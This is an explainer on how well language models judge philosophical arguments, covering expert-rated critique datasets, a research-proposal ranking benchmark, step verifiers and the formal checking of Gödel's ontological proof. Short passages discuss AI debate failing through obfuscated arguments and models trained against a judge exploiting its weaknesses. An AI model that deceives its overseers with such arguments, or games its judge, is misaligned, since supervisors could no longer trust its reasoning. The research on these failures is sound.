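Suppose a model argues for a claim, but 100 new runs from the same question support the claim 55 times and reject it 45 times. The original reasoning then gives almost no reason to believe the claim, since another run might easily have rejected it. Philosophers call evidence like this split an undercutting defeater, which removes the support the reasoning seemed to give without supporting the opposite conclusion.

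A split between attempts doesn't show that the question is open, either. The model may be bad at the question, or it may be reproducing a human dispute. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that every model it tested chose "hard to say" more often on questions that divided three human annotators. Human agreement is not a reliable test, since people can agree on a bad answer or be divided over a question that has a good one.

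If all 100 runs support the claim, we can rule out that the first chain reached it through a chance choice of words. But the runs could still share a mistake that comes from the question or the model's training.

Stability is therefore a minimum requirement for relying on a chain of reasoning, but a stable conclusion still needs an argument. Resampling can help locate the part of the argument that needs attention. In the population example, the conclusion becomes much less common without the premise that nobody is harmed by not being created. A reader who wants to know whether the conclusion is true should examine that premise, and the number of runs that accept it is only weak evidence that it is true.

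## Can a critic judge a philosophical argument without an answer key?

To examine a premise, we weigh the arguments for and against it. A model can help only if it can tell good objections from bad ones, and objections have no answer key either. Researchers use expert ratings of arguments as a substitute and measure how closely a model's ratings match them. By this measure, recent models are fairly good at judging an objection to a stated argument, but they barely beat chance at choosing the better of two research proposals.

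### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Philosophers rarely settle a big question, but people on both sides often agree on which arguments matter. Building on this observation, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that arguments about conceptual questions can be evaluated more easily and less subjectively than their conclusions. They expect this to hold especially when the evaluator can see what the argument responds to.

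Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall. Bob could object that our judgements about killing one person to save five seem to depend on more than the consequences. Or he could object that utilitarianism breaks down if the universe contains infinite amounts of wellbeing. We don't need to know whether utilitarianism is true to see that the first objection is more central, or that the second is harder to dispute. We can also see that the second hardly matters if Alice limited her claim to finite cases.

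Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 texts that argue for a position on topics such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five others rated smaller shares. The raters normally could not see who had written a critique, although it was often obvious when a model had. Each rating has seven parts, each scored from 0 to 1.

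| Part of the rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
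| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a text argues that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that either one would make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. A critic who proves X false lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so the centrality of the critique is about 1/3. Since its strength is 1, it refutes a third of the position.

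Some of the rules for raters would help anyone who reads critiques. "Most philosophers reject this" gets no credit for strength, and a general complaint that the text doesn't justify its claims usually gets none either. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers the critique's correctness rating but not its strength rating. If a model produces nine bad objections and one fatal one, the critique still refutes the position.

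### An objection that fooled a model

One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid because its conclusion can't be false if both premises are true. According to the text, both premises are purely descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other concerns whether some beliefs are true.

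One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rated it 0.9.

The critique is wrong because reporting a claim is different from making it. "Aunt Dahlia believes that the earth is flat" is a statement about Aunt Dahlia, and people who know the earth is round can accept it. Similarly, someone who thinks that nobody has any moral duties can accept premise 1, as long as they don't accept premise 2 as well. A better critique in the dataset attacks premise 2, on the grounds that the argument works only if we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. It doesn't rest on an error, but it is still debatable because premise 2 implies no duty by itself.

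Opus 4 drew the relevant distinction in its chain of reasoning when it wrote that premise 1 "describes a belief", but it still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". It may have recognised the familiar objection that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is", and not checked whether it applied to this premise. Cooper and colleagues picked the example because it was one of the model's largest errors, but they consider it typical in that the model reached a verdict without much thought. When they included examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, of these failures.

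A fresh session would not have prevented this mistake, because the model was already working in one. It was given the argument, the critique and the rating instructions, with no earlier conversation or work of its own that could bias its rating. The experiments on fresh-context critique described earlier used material like faulty code and documents with planted errors, so they don't measure how much hiding the conversation helps with philosophical arguments.

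### How far do experts agree?

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings with a weighted average of their differences, which they call the loss. If Δ stands for the size of the difference between two raters, then

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

For the critique of premise 1, Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on centrality times strength, and by 1 on correctness. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Its average loss over the whole dataset was 0.242.

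To see how well experts agree, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their differences in seven to eight hours of meetings and also in writing. They were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, which took no part in the discussion, had a loss of 0.169.

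For one critique, raters held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true but largely agreed on how strong it was. The thesis predicts exactly this, although a single critique is not much evidence. Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, but three stayed large:

- Raters read one text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
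- One text argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed theirs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because raters differed on how compelling the comparison was.
- One text proposes that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, with forced relocation if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken this objection into account.

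The test shows that a small group of experts can largely agree about arguments if they talk for long enough. It doesn't directly show that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, because the raters did not score the conclusions on a similar scale. They also discussed the arguments together, so they could have talked one another into the same mistakes. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group of raters might have produced different results.

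Cooper's ratings also improved when she rechecked most of them before the discussion. Her loss against the group's final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best models' ratings as she rechecked, but she felt they had helped much less than checking again.

### How close do models come?

In 2025, GPT-5 was the best of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested. The table compares Cooper's first ratings with GPT-5's ratings and with those of three other experts.

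| Second expert | Critiques compared | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Even a perfect judge would have had some loss, because Cooper's first ratings were noisy. If the group's final average on the 52 critiques was right, a perfect judge would have had a loss of about 0.126 against her first ratings, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.

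Newer and larger models were usually better judges than older and smaller ones from the same company, despite a concern that newer models might be worse because developers train them to please users and to avoid questioning accepted ideas.

Switching on a model's reasoning mode made little difference to how well it ranked critiques. Cooper and colleagues measured this with a ranking error, which penalises a model for putting two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with a larger penalty when the expert's ratings are further apart. Random ratings give an error of 0.173, and GPT-5's error was 0.080. Across ten pairs of models, reasoning reduced the error in six, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest change, 0.015, was smaller than the margin of error on any of the scores.

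However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so this compared two kinds of reasoning rather than reasoning with none. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train the reasoning mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

Newer models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it wrote out its reasoning, and 0.065 when it gave only a rating. The test was small and averaged several runs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's.

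By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a model's score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this score on the rated arguments (60%) with scores on a set of decision theory questions (20%) and a consistency test (20%). The highest possible score is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the limit on the rated arguments around August 2027.

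The consistency test needs neither experts nor an answer key. For example, a checker might ask one instance of a model for the probability of A, and another for the probability that A and B are both true. The second should never be higher than the first, so if it is, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not A is true. But a model can pass every such test and still be wrong about A, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

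### Choosing between research proposals

Models do much worse at a related kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The four first scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

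The two pairs worked separately, so Baig and colleagues could check whether a researcher agreed with people who had not been in the same conversation. The table shows how often researchers preferred the same proposal among those that answered the same question. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
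| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement with outsiders rose only among researchers who were strongly confident. Overall it fell slightly, which could be chance. Discussion can evidently make two people agree more with each other without making them agree more with anyone else. The agreement among Cooper's raters therefore calls for caution, since they all joined the same discussions.

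Baig and colleagues had a model sort the transcripts of the discussions by the cause of disagreement. It attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. It attributed 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

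For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the original researcher 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Every other model scored within the margin of error of guessing, about 10 percentage points with so few pairs. These included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

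A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models apparently could not. The researchers behind the 77% estimate had discussed the proposals in their own pairs, which may explain part of the gap.

Another part comes from how the models judge. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although both they and the researchers were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

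When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Hiding part of the context can therefore help a judge even without an answer key, though 18 pairs are too few to estimate how much.

Models may be better at judging critiques than proposals because a critique has a definite target. Whether a critique succeeds depends mostly on its text and the text it criticises, whereas the value of a proposal depends on how experiments will turn out and what the field needs. Writing style may also explain part of the difference. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and that model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could score well partly by recognising the author. In the *TASTE* experiment, one model wrote all the proposals, so style was a much weaker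 clue to quality.

### Persuasive but wrong

A fluent bad argument can fool a judge that relies on style. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the open model Qwen3.6-27B gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of 42 equally weak critiques written by people. The model may have mistaken fluency and confidence for quality. However, some critiques were chosen for the dataset because other models had overrated them, which would make model-written critiques look more deceptive than they usually are.

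After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of these weak critiques a score of 0.9 or more. It kept its overall improvement when the critiques were reworded, so it had not simply memorised suspicious phrases. In a longer training run, its ranking error on new critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. Training on expert ratings can therefore make a model much less likely to overrate empty prose. The next step would be to train models to write arguments that such a judge rates highly, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects that they would then exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

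People can be fooled too, and this is harder to fix. A philosopher who accepts a bad argument about personal identity may never find out, whereas an engineer who accepts one about a bridge may find out when the bridge cracks. Refuting a bad philosophical argument often takes much more work than making it, because a skilled opponent can answer each objection with another plausible claim. If a wrong critique persuaded all the expert raters, it would be recorded as excellent in the dataset, and a model that recognized the error would get a worse score. Matching the experts is a sensible goal for models that reason less well than they do, but it can't show when a model has started to reason better than them.

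Surviving criticism is also weak evidence that a position is sound. When a text is ambiguous, the rating rules require raters to give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This prevents critics from getting high ratings by misreading the text, but it also makes a vague position harder to refute than a precise one. A user whose critic finds no strong objection should check whether the argument was precise enough to refute.

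### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

A different problem comes from research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how debate can fail when one side makes an "obfuscated argument", one so long and intricate that an honest opponent can be confident it contains a mistake without being able to find it.

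Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The opponent can therefore reasonably say that at least one step is probably wrong. But if the judge asks which one, any step the opponent picks will look 99% likely to be right, so the opponent can't show the judge an error while the other side defends every step.

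Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included the clarity rating partly because of it. That rating can help identify arguments that rely on vague language, but not arguments whose steps are all clear but too numerous to check. The rules also reward critiques that point to specific flaws, so a critic who correctly said "this is too long to be reliable" would probably get a low rating for strength. A reader can reasonably ask for a shorter version and give the long one little weight until someone has checked it.

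### A standard that may be partly human

There may not be one correct standard for expert ratings to match. Philosophers often test a general principle against their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure. Two people can agree on every familiar case and still extend a concept differently to a new one, without either necessarily making a mistake. For example, they may agree about ordinary promises but disagree about whether a promise to someone who has died is still binding.

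How much weight to give such judgements, and when to give one up for a simpler theory, may depend on human psychology rather than on anything every good reasoner would discover. In that case, an AI could reason without error and still reach conclusions that people would reject after careful thought. For some questions, human ratings would then be part of what makes an answer right for us, and not just a substitute for a missing answer key.

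When a critique claims that something is intuitive, raters following the rating rules combine their own intuition with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive.

This affects some ratings much more than others. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise confuses reporting a belief with endorsing it, which is a mistake whoever makes it. The comparison between the two people without legs, however, depends on the reader's intuition. So when a model and an expert disagree about an objection, it helps to check whether either has misread the argument or made a logical error, because the other can then point it out. If they only have different intuitions, asking more models adds little, since models with similar training may share the same intuitions.

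## Does a philosophical argument have a first wrong step?

A first wrong step can be wrong in two ways: it can be false, or it can fail to follow from the earlier steps. In philosophy, it helps to keep these apart. Consider a short argument:

1. Everything natural is good for people.
2. Arsenic is natural.
3. So arsenic is good for people.

The argument is valid, so a verifier that only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones will pass it. The mistake is in premise 1, which is a starting assumption, and rejecting that premise requires knowledge about the world.

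A mathematics problem supplies the premises. If it says that a baker made 12 trays of 15 rolls, nobody disputes that, so nearly all the errors are in the steps that follow. Philosophers choose their own premises, and mostly disagree about those. Step-level checking therefore works best on the inferences in a philosophical argument, which are disputed less often than the premises.

### An argument with several possible mistakes

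Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known problem is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living" (quoted in Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*).

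Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads by steps that each look acceptable to the Repugnant Conclusion, which most people find hard to believe. Suppose we measure welfare on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | People | Welfare of each person | Average | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion, plus 10 billion others | 100 for the first group, 50 for the others | 75 | 1,500 |
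| B | 20 billion | 80 | 80 | 1,600 |

A+ leaves everyone in A exactly as they were and adds people whose lives are well worth living, so it seems no worse than A. B has as many people as A+, and the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that B has higher average welfare, higher total welfare and more equality. B therefore seems better than A+, and so better than A.

We can then repeat both steps starting from B. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.8. After 20 rounds and 40 comparisons, we reach a population Z of about 10 quadrillion people, each with a welfare of 1.2. If every comparison is right and we can chain them, Z is better than A.

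Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, presents the paradox as four claims that cannot all be true. In simpler words, they are:

- Adding people with good lives, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.
- If two populations are the same size, the one with higher average welfare and more equality is better.
- "Better than" is transitive, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
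- A is better than Z.

Software could confirm that these claims conflict, but it couldn't determine which one to give up. Philosophers have defended many ways to resolve the conflict, and the first mistake is in a different place under each one.

| View | First wrong step in the argument from A to Z |
|---|---|
| The outcome with the higher average welfare is better | Comparison 1, because adding people lowers the average from 100 to 75 |
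| No number of lives below 70 makes up for losing the lives above 70 | Comparison 4, where the best-off people drop from 80 to 64 |
| Adding a life improves an outcome only if its welfare is above 20, and otherwise makes it worse or no better | Comparison 11, where the added people have a welfare of 16 |
| "Better than" is not transitive | No single comparison, since the mistake is chaining them together |
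| Z is better than A | None |

The thresholds of 70 and 20 are only examples, and changing them would move the mistake to another round.

Each way of avoiding the conclusion has implications that are hard to accept. If only the average matters, adding a billion people with miserable lives at −50 is better than adding ten billion with good lives at 50, because the average falls to 86 in the first case and 75 in the second. With a threshold at 70, a single life at 71 can matter more than any number of lives at 69. Someone who gives up transitivity may have to say that B is better than A+, that A+ is no worse than A, and that A is better than B.

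Even the argument's validity is open to dispute. *Repugnant Conclusion* notes that it assumes full comparability: of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. This may be false. Someone may think that a career in law is neither better nor worse than a career in music, and still think so after the law firm offers slightly more pay. The better-paid law job is better than the original, and the original is no worse than music, but it does not follow that the better-paid job is better than music. In the same way, A+ could be no worse than A, and B better than A+, without B being better than A. Adding comparability as a premise makes the argument valid again, but moves the dispute to that premise.

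The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sorts responses to the conclusion into eight groups, including revising the notion of a life worth living, rejecting transitivity and accepting the conclusion. Twenty-nine authors signed the statement by Zuber and colleagues in 2021. Its main claim is that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and it does not choose among the eight groups of responses.

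The authors accept this claim for different reasons. Some distrust our intuitions about very large numbers, or suspect that we imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Some read the formal proofs in the field as arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough. Each author accepts at least one of the arguments in the statement, and some reject one or more of the others.

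The statement also reports that Parfit later called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't reject a strong argument merely by saying that its conclusion is implausible.

A verifier that must name the first wrong step has to choose one row of the table. If it learned from human labels, it would tend to choose the row its annotators favoured, and its output would look the same as when it catches an arithmetic error. It would be more useful to know which claims conflict and what giving up each one would commit us to.

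### What a computer could settle about Gödel's proof

Logicians have used a computer to check Kurt Gödel's famous, brief argument for the existence of God. Gödel showed it to Dana Scott in spring 1970, and Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo formalised Scott's version in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013).

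Gödel calls a being God-like if it has every "positive" property. He says little about what "positive" means, but sets out axioms that positive properties should satisfy. Scott's version has five:

1. Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
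5. Necessary existence is positive.

The proof first shows that, for each positive property, something could have it. A property that nothing could have would imply every property, including its own negation, because there could never be a counterexample. If such a property were positive, its negation would also be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible.

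Such a being would exist necessarily, because necessary existence is positive. The proof uses a logic of possibility and necessity in which whatever is possibly necessary is true, so a God-like being exists. The detailed version of this second half needs Axiom 4.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo first wrote out a detailed proof by hand and translated the axioms, definitions and theorems into a formal language. One program confirmed that the axioms were consistent, and two others proved the theorems automatically. They then formalised the argument in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle. They also found that the proof works in a weaker logic than S5, which is usually assumed.

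The greater surprise was in Gödel's own manuscript, which defines an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's properties. Scott's definition adds that the thing must have the property itself. Without this addition, the axioms contradict each other:

1. A property that nothing can have implies every property, so it counts as an essence of everything.
2. A thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can have the impossible property, so nothing exists necessarily.
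3. Necessary existence is therefore impossible as well, and it implies the impossible property.
4. Necessary existence is positive by axiom, so the impossible property must be positive too.
5. But the other axioms rule that out, as the first part of the proof showed.

According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, the contradiction in Gödel's premises went unnoticed from the early 1970s until 2013, when the theorem prover Leo-II detected it. The researchers then needed considerable time to understand the program's proof. A verifier that only tested whether each of Gödel's steps follows could have missed the contradiction, because every conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Detecting it requires a separate test of whether the premises can all be true together.

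Even a proven contradiction doesn't single out one wrong step. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) describe two repairs that each make the axioms consistent. The first is Scott's addition to the definition of essence. Gödel's earlier notes include the same addition, so he may have left it out of the manuscript by mistake. The second repair keeps the manuscript's definition but changes the meaning of "implies" so that an impossible property no longer implies every property.

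The consistent version still implies modal collapse, the disputed claim that everything true is necessarily true. This would mean that if you drank tea this morning, you could not have drunk coffee instead. Many readers would take this as a sign that some axiom is false, but Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel welcomed it. A computer can prove that the collapse follows from the axioms, but it cannot determine whether the collapse is a defect. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo likewise write that discussing the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

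### Refuting a claim about the proof

Formal checking can still settle some philosophical disputes. Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that modal collapse occurs in any theory in which the positive properties form an "ultrafilter" generated by God. Roughly, an ultrafilter contains either a given property or its negation, but not both, and it contains everything that its members imply, separately or together. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller, 2026) refutes this argument with a small counterexample checked in Isabelle. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the formalisation.

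The counterexample has two possible worlds and one individual. A property is positive in a world exactly when the individual has it there. The individual therefore has every positive property in both worlds, so it is God-like and exists necessarily. But a statement such as "it is raining" can be true in one world and false in the other, so not everything true is necessary.

Axiom 4 fails here because the property of being such that it is raining is positive in only one world. Benzmüller proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, axiom 4 is equivalent to modal collapse.

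The other side could reply that an ultrafilter, in their sense, has to be the same in every world. Benzmüller accepts that their claim is true on that reading, at least for properties as Gödel understood them. They would then disagree only about what counts as part of the ultrafilter structure. He also says that his formal methods do not settle whether we have any independent reason to think a God-like being is possible.

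*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) moves the formalisation from Isabelle to Lean and then to automated provers, so that the results do not depend on one proof assistant. It lists questions that a prover can answer, such as which axioms an argument uses, whether they are consistent and whether they imply modal collapse. They all concern how the axioms relate to one another or to their consequences, so an argument can have satisfactory answers to every question and still have a false premise.

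### Language models as translators

Specialists did most of this formalisation, but language models can now attempt it for ordinary arguments. *ReviewScore* (2025) formalises objections in peer reviews of scientific papers. A model extracts an objection's conclusion and reasons, rewrites them as premises and a conclusion, and translates these into logical formulas. It then writes a program that tests validity with Z3, an automated reasoning tool. The method also checks for circularity, where the conclusion is already among the premises. It repeats the reconstruction until the argument is valid and faithful to the original objection.

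*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar procedure and tells the model to add implicit premises where needed. A program finds every smallest set of premises that proves the conclusion and drops any premise that appears in none of them.

This makes hidden assumptions visible, but it also makes validity easy to achieve. Take the argument "Pigs feel pain, so it is wrong to eat them." Adding "It is wrong to eat anything that feels pain" makes it valid. So does adding "It is wrong to eat anything that feels pain if we have other food" and "We have other food." These versions have different weaknesses, but a logic checker would accept both. We can make any argument valid by adding the premise "If the other premises are true, so is the conclusion." It is harder to find the premise that the author relied on, or the most plausible one that would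 make the argument valid.

It is unclear how well models do this for moral philosophy. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) found that scores levelled off at around 0.5 in a preliminary test. They suspected that models were refusing to engage with some theories, but the chains they read from Claude Opus 4.5 didn't support this. Some of the lost points came from the design of the task, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

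### Step labels need a known answer

Math-Shepherd labels a step by counting how many continuations from it reach the right answer, so it needs an answer key. Under this method, the step "A+ is not worse than A" would probably get a low score if the answer in the key were "A is better than Z", because accepting the step makes the opposite conclusion easier to reach. It would probably get a higher score if the answer were "Z is better than A". We would learn little about the step itself, because its score would mostly reflect the conclusion we had already assumed.

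Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, replace the missing answer key with a model judge calibrated on a few human ratings. A step gets a positive label if the judge approves of more than half of its continuations. This makes sense for qualities that depend on people's reactions, such as how engaging an explanation is. In philosophy, it would measure whether a step tends to lead to conclusions or arguments that the judge approves of.

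Having a model check each step several times and taking the majority vote doesn't require an answer key either. But a vote on whether adding happy people can make an outcome worse would mostly reflect the model's own view.

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on 14 subjects, including philosophy and law, using college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 16 chains of reasoning for each of 5,750 questions. Llama 3.1 70B, given the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps, then looked for the first bad step in each chain.

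The researchers hand-checked a sample of 30 chains that the model had passed and 60 that it had flagged. They agreed with its judgement on 83% of the passed chains and 70% of the flagged ones. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions from the prompt, agreement on these two groups fell to 7% and 62%. Presumably the model then flagged nearly every chain it had passed before. Because they removed both at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the missing answer.

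The definitions would also work poorly for contested premises. They count a step as bad if it contradicts the correct answer, or if checking it takes extensive effort. Nobody can quickly check the claim that adding happy people can make an outcome worse, so a strict labeller might mark both it and its denial as bad.

Still, training on many subjects helped VersaPRM, which did better in every subject than the verifiers trained only on mathematics. Weighting votes by those verifiers' scores changed accuracy on philosophy questions very little. A plain vote over 16 chains was right 44.8% of the time, and votes weighted by the two verifiers that the paper reports in detail were right 44.7% and 45.2% of the time. On mathematics questions, the better of the two verifiers raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

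This shows that a verifier can learn to help with philosophy questions that have an answer key. Such questions might cover which view a philosopher held or whether one statement follows from another, but a key for a live dispute would have to assume that one side is right. Zeng and colleagues also measured how often VersaPRM helped to choose the right answer, which is weaker evidence that it can find a wrong step than a direct test would be. They leave harder, open-ended problems to future work.

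### Giving each premise a probability

We can estimate how likely each premise is to be true instead of marking it right or wrong. Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each with a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This resembles the earlier calculation for long chains, except that the probabilities here are our confidence in the claims rather than a model's chances of avoiding a mistake.

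Premises are rarely independent. If premise i has probability p_i and there are n premises, all we can say without further information is that

max(0, p₁ + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest p_i

If ten premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how they are related. Suppose there are ten equally likely possibilities. The chance is 0% if a different premise is false in each one, and 90% if all ten premises are false in the same one and true in the rest. The range is much narrower when the premises are more certain. For ten premises at 99%, it is 90% to 99%.

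Premises that share a doubtful concept tend to fail together, which moves the result toward the upper limit. For example, if "a life worth living" has no clear meaning, several premises of the Mere Addition argument become doubtful at once.

Premises can also conflict. The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript follows from three axioms, so they cannot all be true, however plausible each one looks. The probabilities we assign to each axiom being false should therefore add up to at least 100%. Someone who was 90% sure of each axiom had a total of only 30%, and could not have known this was too low without seeing the contradiction.

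The four claims in the population paradox work the same way. If we are 90% sure that adding good lives does not make things worse, and 95% sure of both the equality claim and transitivity, our doubts about these three add up to 20%. We must then be at least 80% sure that the fourth claim is false, so we can give no more than 20% to the claim that A is better than Z. Someone who is more confident than that has to lower at least one of the other numbers. This doesn't identify the wrong step, but it does show when a set of beliefs can't be right as it stands. (It also assumes that moral claims are true or false, which some philosophers deny.)

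A low chance that all the premises are true does not mean that the conclusion is probably false. If c is the chance that the conclusion is true even though at least one premise is false, then for a valid argument

P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(at least one premise false) × c

With independent premises at 90%, the first term is 0.35. If c is 0.5, the probability of the conclusion is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 67%. If c is 0.1, it is about 41%. The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, because there may be another argument for it, or the same argument may work with a weaker premise. For example, "Every animal feels pain" is false if sponges don't feel pain, but an argument about pigs doesn't need the premise to cover sponges.

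### Does a more detailed argument always score worse?

If we split each of the ten premises in two and again give each part a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true falls from 35% to 12%, assuming independence. The argument has not changed, so a score that depends on how finely we divide it seems arbitrary. Authors could also raise their score by leaving assumptions out.

The mistake is giving the parts the same probability as the whole. Suppose we are 90% sure that fish feel pain. We can split this into the claim that fish are conscious and the claim that they feel pain if they are conscious. Anything that feels pain is conscious, so the first part must have a probability of at least 90%. If it is 92%, the chance that fish feel pain, given that they are conscious, must be 0.90/0.92, or about 98%, because the two must multiply to 90%.

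This works for any number of premises, even when they depend on each other, if we estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

P(all true) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

With these conditional probabilities, splitting a premise can't change the result unless we also change our minds. In practice, people and models may give each premise a familiar number like 90% without checking what it implies for the whole argument. To detect this, we can ask some instances of a model for the probability of the original premise and others for the conditional probabilities of its parts, then check whether the parts' probabilities multiply to the original.

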